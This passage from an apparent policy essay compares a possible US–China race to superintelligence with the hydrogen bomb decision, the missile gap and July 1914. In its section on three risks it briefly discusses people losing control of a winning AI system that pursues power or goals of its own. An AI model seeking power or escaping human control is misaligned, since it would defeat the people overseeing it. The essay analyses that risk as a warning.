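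Studies of this kind have a deeper problem, which *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) calls a selection effect. If an arms race deters both sides from ever having a serious dispute, a study of disputes leaves it out. The invented numbers below show how misleading this can be.

| | Pairs of rivals | Pairs with a dispute | Wars | Wars per dispute | Wars per pair |
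|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| Not racing | 100 | 60 | 15 | 25% | 15% |

Looking only at disputes could make racing appear to double the danger, even if racing pairs fought fewer wars. Gibler and colleagues instead identified arms races among long-standing rivals, whether or not the rivals had a dispute. They found that racing pairs had more disputes and more wars, which counts against the idea that arms races usually deter conflict.

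Finding that arms races preceded wars doesn't prove that the races caused them. An essay republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that hostile states tend both to arm and to fight, so one would expect races before wars even if arming had no effect. Comparing rivals with other rivals reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some rivals are more hostile than others.

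Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether a build-up is a state's best way to protect itself. If it is, the state should arm even at some risk of war. A build-up that doesn't suit the state's situation makes it less safe and war unnecessarily likely. In later work he accepts that arming can make sense when attack is easier than defence, when a declining state faces a rising one, or when a new technology makes the leader's existing weapons obsolete. People who want to race for superintelligence could argue that the first and third conditions apply. But they would need to be right about the technology, and leaders have often armed on the basis of belief alone.

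Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that arms races over the quality of weapons are less likely to end in war than races over their quantity, partly because each invention gives the side that is behind a chance to catch up. The AI rivalry is mostly a competition in quality, so his argument is mildly reassuring. It would be less reassuring if one invention allowed the leader to make all the later ones first.

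### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years before most American analysts had expected it. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. On 31 January 1950, about four months later, he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue.

He had first received advice against a crash programme. The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and all eight members present opposed one. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon, which they feared might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would probably detect a major test by anyone who broke the pledge, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it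 already had. Katzke and Futerman now recommend a similar conditional commitment for superintelligence.

The commissioners opposed the bomb by three to two, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff and influential members of Congress wanted it. Truman then appointed a committee of the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who had doubts. The three met as a group only twice, and their final meeting with the president lasted about seven minutes. According to an official who was there, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

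The decision was less hasty than the seven minutes suggest, since officials had been writing memoranda for months and Truman had probably already made up his mind. His question about whether the Russians could build the bomb is more revealing. It mattered, but so did how much worse off the United States would be if they built it first, and whether they would hold back if the Americans did. Like the British author of the 1903 railway memorandum, Truman seems to have given little thought to the possibility that neither side would build.

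The physicist Herbert York, who had worked on American bombs, later argued that waiting to develop the hydrogen bomb would have been fairly safe. The United States had a large stock of atomic bombs, and he thought it could have caught up even if it had started in earnest only after a Soviet test. But the Soviet Union was already working on its own hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. York and Sakharov may both have been right, in which case a pledge of restraint would have failed but done the Americans little harm. The weak premise in the argument about time would then be the one about how much harm comes from being second.

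Secrecy narrowed the debate over the hydrogen bomb. The public learned of the project partly because a senator, Edwin Johnson, mentioned it on television in November 1949. The following spring, the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* destroy copies of an issue that contained an article on the bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The public did not learn in detail why the commission's scientific advisers had objected to the bomb until the government released their report in the 1970s. This secrecy predated the Soviet atomic test of 1949, since Congress had imposed strict atomic secrecy in 1946, but the test raised the stakes of a decision that only a small group could discuss.

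### The missile gap

Truman was right that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, but a few years later many Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force. In 1958, after the launch of Sputnik and Khrushchev's empty boasts, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

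Most of the correction to the 1958 estimate came from satellite photographs. The United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite in August 1960, and that one flight covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. The correction took about three years, a long delay for a government that was deciding how many missiles to buy.

President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the missile gap earlier, because U-2 flights had found no sign of a large Soviet missile force. But the planes had photographed only part of the country, and he could not show voters the evidence without revealing the flights, which he did not want to do. This secrecy helped the false belief in a gap persist. The belief was also useful to some Americans. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates than the other services, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in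 1960. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where much of the lobbying about China comes from technology companies that know more than the public and profit from competitive policies.

Neither side relaxed after better information showed the Americans that they were ahead. Kennedy's administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 one of its officials publicly described American superiority, so the Soviets knew their bluff had failed. Some historians count this disclosure among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

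The evidence that rivalry reduces caution is more mixed. The Air Force put its first Atlas missiles into service while it was still testing the design, and retired them all by 1965. This haste fits that claim, but the Air Force had decided to overlap testing and deployment in the mid-1950s, before Sputnik and before most Americans had heard of a missile gap.

### July 1914

After the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary took 25 days to send Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour deadline. Within twelve days of the ultimatum, Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war.

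Much of the haste came from plans for mobilisation, in which armies called up reservists and moved them to the frontier by rail. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Its generals planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia was fully ready, so each day's head start for Russia made the plan less likely to work. German troops also had to seize the Belgian forts at Liège within days, so mobilising left almost no time to negotiate before invading. Russia's generals warned the tsar that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a full one. He approved the full one on 29 July, withdrew his approval that evening, and gave it again the next day.

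Secrecy inside governments made this worse. The German chancellor apparently learned of the planned attack on Liège only at the end of July. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August whether the army could march only against Russia, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise such a change. In 1913 the staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern campaign. Had civilians known more about these plans, they could have debated them for years in peacetime, rather than in the hours left when they finally asked.

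The armaments themselves probably mattered as well as the timetables. According to Military Strategy Magazine, people who think arms races create urgency and blind leaders to some of their options treat the First World War as a classic example, and attribute Germany's key decisions to fear of falling behind its enemies. Moltke's remarks to the foreign secretary in the spring of 1914 give this view some support. He said that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years and that it would be better to fight before then. This was an argument for preventive war, and in the last days of July the fear of mobilising second added an argument for pre-emptive war.

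The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that the timetables forced leaders into war. He argues that they understood general mobilisation meant war and accepted the risk. If he is right, their haste was more a result of their decisions than a cause. Even then, Moltke's answer to the Kaiser would show that a plan made for speed can remove options a leader wants in a crisis.

In all three cases, very few people knew enough to object. Fear of the rival shortened deliberation most clearly in 1914, when war plans gave an advantage to whoever moved first. In 1949, Truman had months to decide but lacked a serious study of the alternative.

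### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Most comparisons with AI start from nuclear weapons, which differ from it in several ways that affect how a rivalry might go.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival can count | Silos, bombers and submarines | Data centres and many of the chips, but not what a model can do |
| Who builds it | Governments and their contractors | Mostly companies with paying customers |
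| Civilian use | None for the weapons, though reactors use related technology | The same model can serve a hospital and an army |
| Finishing line | None, but a state can have enough to deter | None, unless a system that improves itself makes a lead permanent |
| Danger to the builder | Accidents, theft and retaliation | All of these, and a system that pursues goals of its own |

Belief in the missile gap ended because a photograph of an empty field was good evidence that it held no missile. A photograph of a data centre reveals much less about a rival's AI, so false beliefs about that AI could last longer than belief in the missile gap did.

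Companies weaken the nuclear comparison because they spread what they know by selling it and would compete even without rivalry between states. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, Paul Triolo goes further and writes that the companies with China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to its army. Even if that is still true, an army can buy or download a civilian model, so the company's intentions don't determine how the model will be used.

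Civilian uses also make restraint harder, because a government that gives up an AI system may lose medical research and economic growth, which it would not lose by giving up a missile. But both rivals can gain from the same medical discovery, so they have more to lose from a breakdown in relations than two countries that only threaten each other.

Nuclear states had a rough idea of how many weapons were enough. Once a state could survive an attack with enough weapons left to destroy the attacker, more weapons added little. The superpowers built far more than that, but the threshold gave people who wanted to stop the buildup a basis for their argument. Nobody has proposed a similar measure for AI that both rival governments accept. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects to calling even today's nuclear programmes a race, because the United States needs more than a decade to develop one cruise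 missile and about 25 years to develop and build one class of submarine. By that standard, AI development looks much more like a race than today's nuclear programmes do, since new models break records every few weeks.

### Three ways to lose

The danger to the builder is central to the argument that Rendall and colleagues made in October 2026. They think that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three risks:

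1. China might win. At most one side can come first, and nothing guarantees that it would be the Americans.
2. The race might start a war. It would encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions, make the balance of power hard to judge and raise fears that it was shifting. Taiwan makes all this more dangerous, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.
3. People might lose control of the winning system, whichever country built it. A race leaves less time and money for making AI safe, rewards developers who loosen restraints, and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

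The first two risks are familiar from the Cold War. The third is new, because a hydrogen bomb has no goals. As evidence for it, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey measures opinion, and its respondents had little experience of systems like those of 2026, but that summer's incidents make the worry hard to dismiss as science fiction.

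The first risk is the least convincing reason not to race, because a country that stays out can also lose, and may be more likely to. Suppose China would reach superintelligence first 30 per cent of the time if both countries raced, 80 per cent of the time if only China did, and never if it didn't race. Suppose also that China would be 70 per cent likely to race if the United States did. China's chance of coming first is then 21 per cent if the United States races. If the United States holds back, that chance is 16 per cent if China is 20 per cent likely to race anyway, and 40 per cent if China is 50 per cent likely to. With these numbers, holding back makes an American defeat less likely only if China is less than about 26 per cent likely to race unprovoked. People who think China is already racing will therefore find only the second and third risks persuasive.

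Those two may be enough, though a government can accept a terrible risk if it fears its rival more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. Both sides in the Cold War understood the danger the slogan referred to, but officials who think superintelligence is far-fetched may run the third risk without deciding to.

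### Whether there is an AI race

Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that neither the United States nor China has yet imposed the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also point out that the United States repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, which a government set on winning would be unlikely to do. That last point is weaker now that Washington has renewed some controls.

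A government's public behaviour is also limited evidence. In 1949 the Soviet Union said nothing about its hydrogen bomb work, which was well under way, and in the late 1950s it boasted about missiles it didn't have. Alibaba's roadmap towards superintelligence at least shows that one large Chinese company wants to be seen aiming for it, but outsiders don't know whether Beijing has ordered anything similar.

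Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the idea of a race more generally in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They first argue that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. A lead in AI is temporary, they say, and a state could make it permanent only by conquering its rival, disarming it or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who want this should say so openly.

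Arbel and Tokson's second argument is that knowledge is "leaky". Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore also speed up its rival. They admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where know-how lies in factories and experienced workers.

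That exception matters because AI depends on the same chips. Leaks also don't necessarily close a gap, because a follower that copies each advance some months late can remain that far behind indefinitely. Estimates of the American lead roughly fit this pattern.

An AI system that improves itself could give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns to research usually diminish and because the supply of chips, factories and electricity would limit the system's progress. They note that China is adding electricity supply very quickly. But their case depends on how fast such a system would improve, which nobody knows. They rely more on the argument that racing to build superintelligence before anyone can control it would be reckless, even if the winner did gain a lasting advantage.

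Most of these arguments are against the idea that somebody can win an AI race. There could still be an arms race in the older sense, since states can go on reacting to each other's preparations forever. Arbel and Tokson describe AI as an ongoing competition and think an American lead is worth having. But they object to treating that lead as so valuable that nobody may weigh the drawbacks of pursuing it, when governments weigh the drawbacks of medicines and power stations.

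### What race talk does

A race that exists mainly in people's minds can still have effects. Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that makes itself true. When American officials talk of a race, they spend and deregulate accordingly, and China's response then seems to prove them right. Triolo makes nearly the same argument about the belief that the first country to build AI as capable as people would gain a decisive advantage. He fears that China might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were about to build such AI with chips made there.

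The first half of the loop is easy to observe in Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build such AI. Senators from both parties also describe AI as a contest. The Republican Ted Cruz has spoken of beating China by out-innovating it, and the Democrat Chuck Schumer has warned that a country that falls behind in AI will fall behind "everywhere". The second half is harder to show. China has changed its policies in response to American export controls, but it would probably have responded to the controls whatever Americans called the competition.

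The word "race" has been used both to condemn military buildups and to encourage them. Mahnken and colleagues trace its first use in this sense in the House of Commons to 1894, when William Randal Cremer, who favoured international arbitration, condemned a "mad race of naval expenditures". In 1907 a German admiral advised against building battleships faster because Germany would be blamed for starting an arms race. By 1908 enthusiasts were using the word to urge governments on, and the British courtier Lord Esher wanted his country to build two ships for every German one and win. Calling AI a race can also serve as a warning or as encouragement. In 2017, before he founded Anthropic, Amodei warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo contrasts this remark with Amodei's later support for staying ahead.

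### Restraint during the Cold War

The Cold War also gave governments reasons to deliberate at length. Because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, the US Air Force paid RAND to study where to base its bombers, and a team under Albert Wohlstetter spent years on the question in the early 1950s. The team found that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy much of the force on its overseas bases, and the Air Force changed its plans.

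Secrecy sometimes gave leaders time as well. When American analysts found Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued. On the first day, many of them favoured an air strike. Kennedy later said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act within 24 hours.

The crisis frightened both governments into further precautions. In 1963 they set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In 1972 they limited their missile launchers and promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, and in 1987 they accepted inspections on each other's territory. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, attribute the absence of war between the great powers partly to direct communication and to decision times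 of hours. They add that the superpowers sometimes only barely avoided war, and they expect AI to weaken some of these safeguards.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline 14 years after the first Soviet bomb and agreed to limit missile launchers after 23 years. The United States and China moved faster in agreeing on their AI incident channel, which came less than four years after ChatGPT made language models famous, but they have not agreed to any limits. The 1972 agreement also shows how hard it is to choose what to limit. It covered launchers because satellites could count them, but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides then added more warheads to their missiles. An agreement that limited only data centres and chips could similarly lead countries to compete on better algorithms.
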